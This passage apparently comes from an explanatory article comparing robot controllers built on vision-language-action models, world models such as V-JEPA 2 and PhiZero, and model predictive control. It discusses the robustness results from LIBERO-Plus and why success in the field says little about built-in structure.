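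Later tests in simulation suggest that even the understanding of instructions can be fragile. In 2025, Senyu Fei and colleagues introduced LIBERO-Plus, which changes details of a standard set of simulated household tasks. Moderate changes to the position of the camera or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further tests showed that the VLAs tended to ignore the instructions completely. If a scene always comes with the same task in the training data, a network can learn to act on the picture alone. Fine-tuning on narrow data can thus leave an LLM's knowledge unused, as apparently happened with the orbit model's information about force.

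### Controllers built on world models

A controller can instead predict the results of several actions and choose the best. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 was used this way in a 2025 experiment. The model first learned from more than a million hours of video without text. Its developers then trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how each movement would change V-JEPA 2's internal summary of the scene. Given a picture of the goal, a planner simulated hundreds of possible movements. The robot made the one predicted to bring the summary closest to that of the goal, and the planner repeated the process.

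Robot arms using V-JEPA 2 to plan their movements, in two laboratories that were not in the training data, picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a controller that maps pictures directly to actions, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The comparison favours planning with a world model over imitation, but it does not show how V-JEPA 2 would compare with a VLA like RT-2, because Octo did not start from a multimodal LLM. Planning was slow, at about 16 seconds per movement, though a planner that used Cosmos, a video generator that has to produce whole pictures, took about four minutes.

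World models can also start from a multimodal LLM. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the changes in a short video into 256 symbols from a learned vocabulary of about 25,000. A multimodal LLM with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on millions of clips, predicts these symbols from the first frame and a description of the action, and a video generator turns them into pictures. PhiZero scored 41.2 on the corrected version of Physics-IQ, compared with 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video and 21.2 for the generator PhiZero builds on. The gain over that generator may come from the LLM, the symbols or the extra training clips. A comparison with an LLM that starts from random weights would show how much the LLM's pretraining contributes.

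### Equations in robot control

Robots have one advantage over weather models, which is that their makers know the length and weight of every limb. Model predictive control uses this knowledge directly. The controller looks for the actions that minimise

cost(s₁, a₁) + cost(s₂, a₂) + … + cost(s_H, a_H), with s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),

where H is the number of steps it looks ahead and f comes from the equations of motion for the robot's body. It carries out the first action, measures the new state and solves the problem again, often many times a second. The cost might include the distance from the intended path and the force each motor uses. If someone attaches a heavier gripper, an engineer can change one number in f, whereas a VLA might need new recordings.

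Model predictive control is still in commercial use, sometimes with a learned part. Boston Dynamics reported in 2024 that its four-legged robot Spot uses it to walk and that a network trained by reinforcement learning helps to choose the controller's settings. In many VLAs, the network specifies where the gripper should go, and a conventional controller works out the motor commands in a fast feedback loop. Gao and colleagues note that this lets slow planning and rapid corrections coexist. Engineers can describe the robot's own body exactly with equations, but they cannot describe kitchens and instructions that way, so the network handles those.

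### Why success in the field does not settle the question

Working systems differ in many ways besides their inductive bias. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021 and another learned ensemble on data up to 2018, and the researchers warn against attributing any advantage to the modelling approach alone. Both record studies used the 2022 version of the IFS ensemble, and ECMWF has since increased its resolution. Comparisons of computing also leave out the decades that public agencies spent on the numerical models that produced the networks' training data. In robotics, the amount of recorded practice, the quality of the robot's hands and cameras, and the engineers' time can all affect the success rate.

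The experiments that changed one thing at a time, such as training FourCastNet without strong cyclones or RT-2 without pretraining, are more informative. To test built-in structure as directly, researchers could train a network like GraphCast and a hybrid like NeuralGCM on the same years of data, at the same resolution and with equal computing power, then compare them on storms stronger than any in those years.

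None of these weather models or robot controllers uses an LLM to write the program that makes the predictions, so their success or failure is weak evidence of how well that approach would work.
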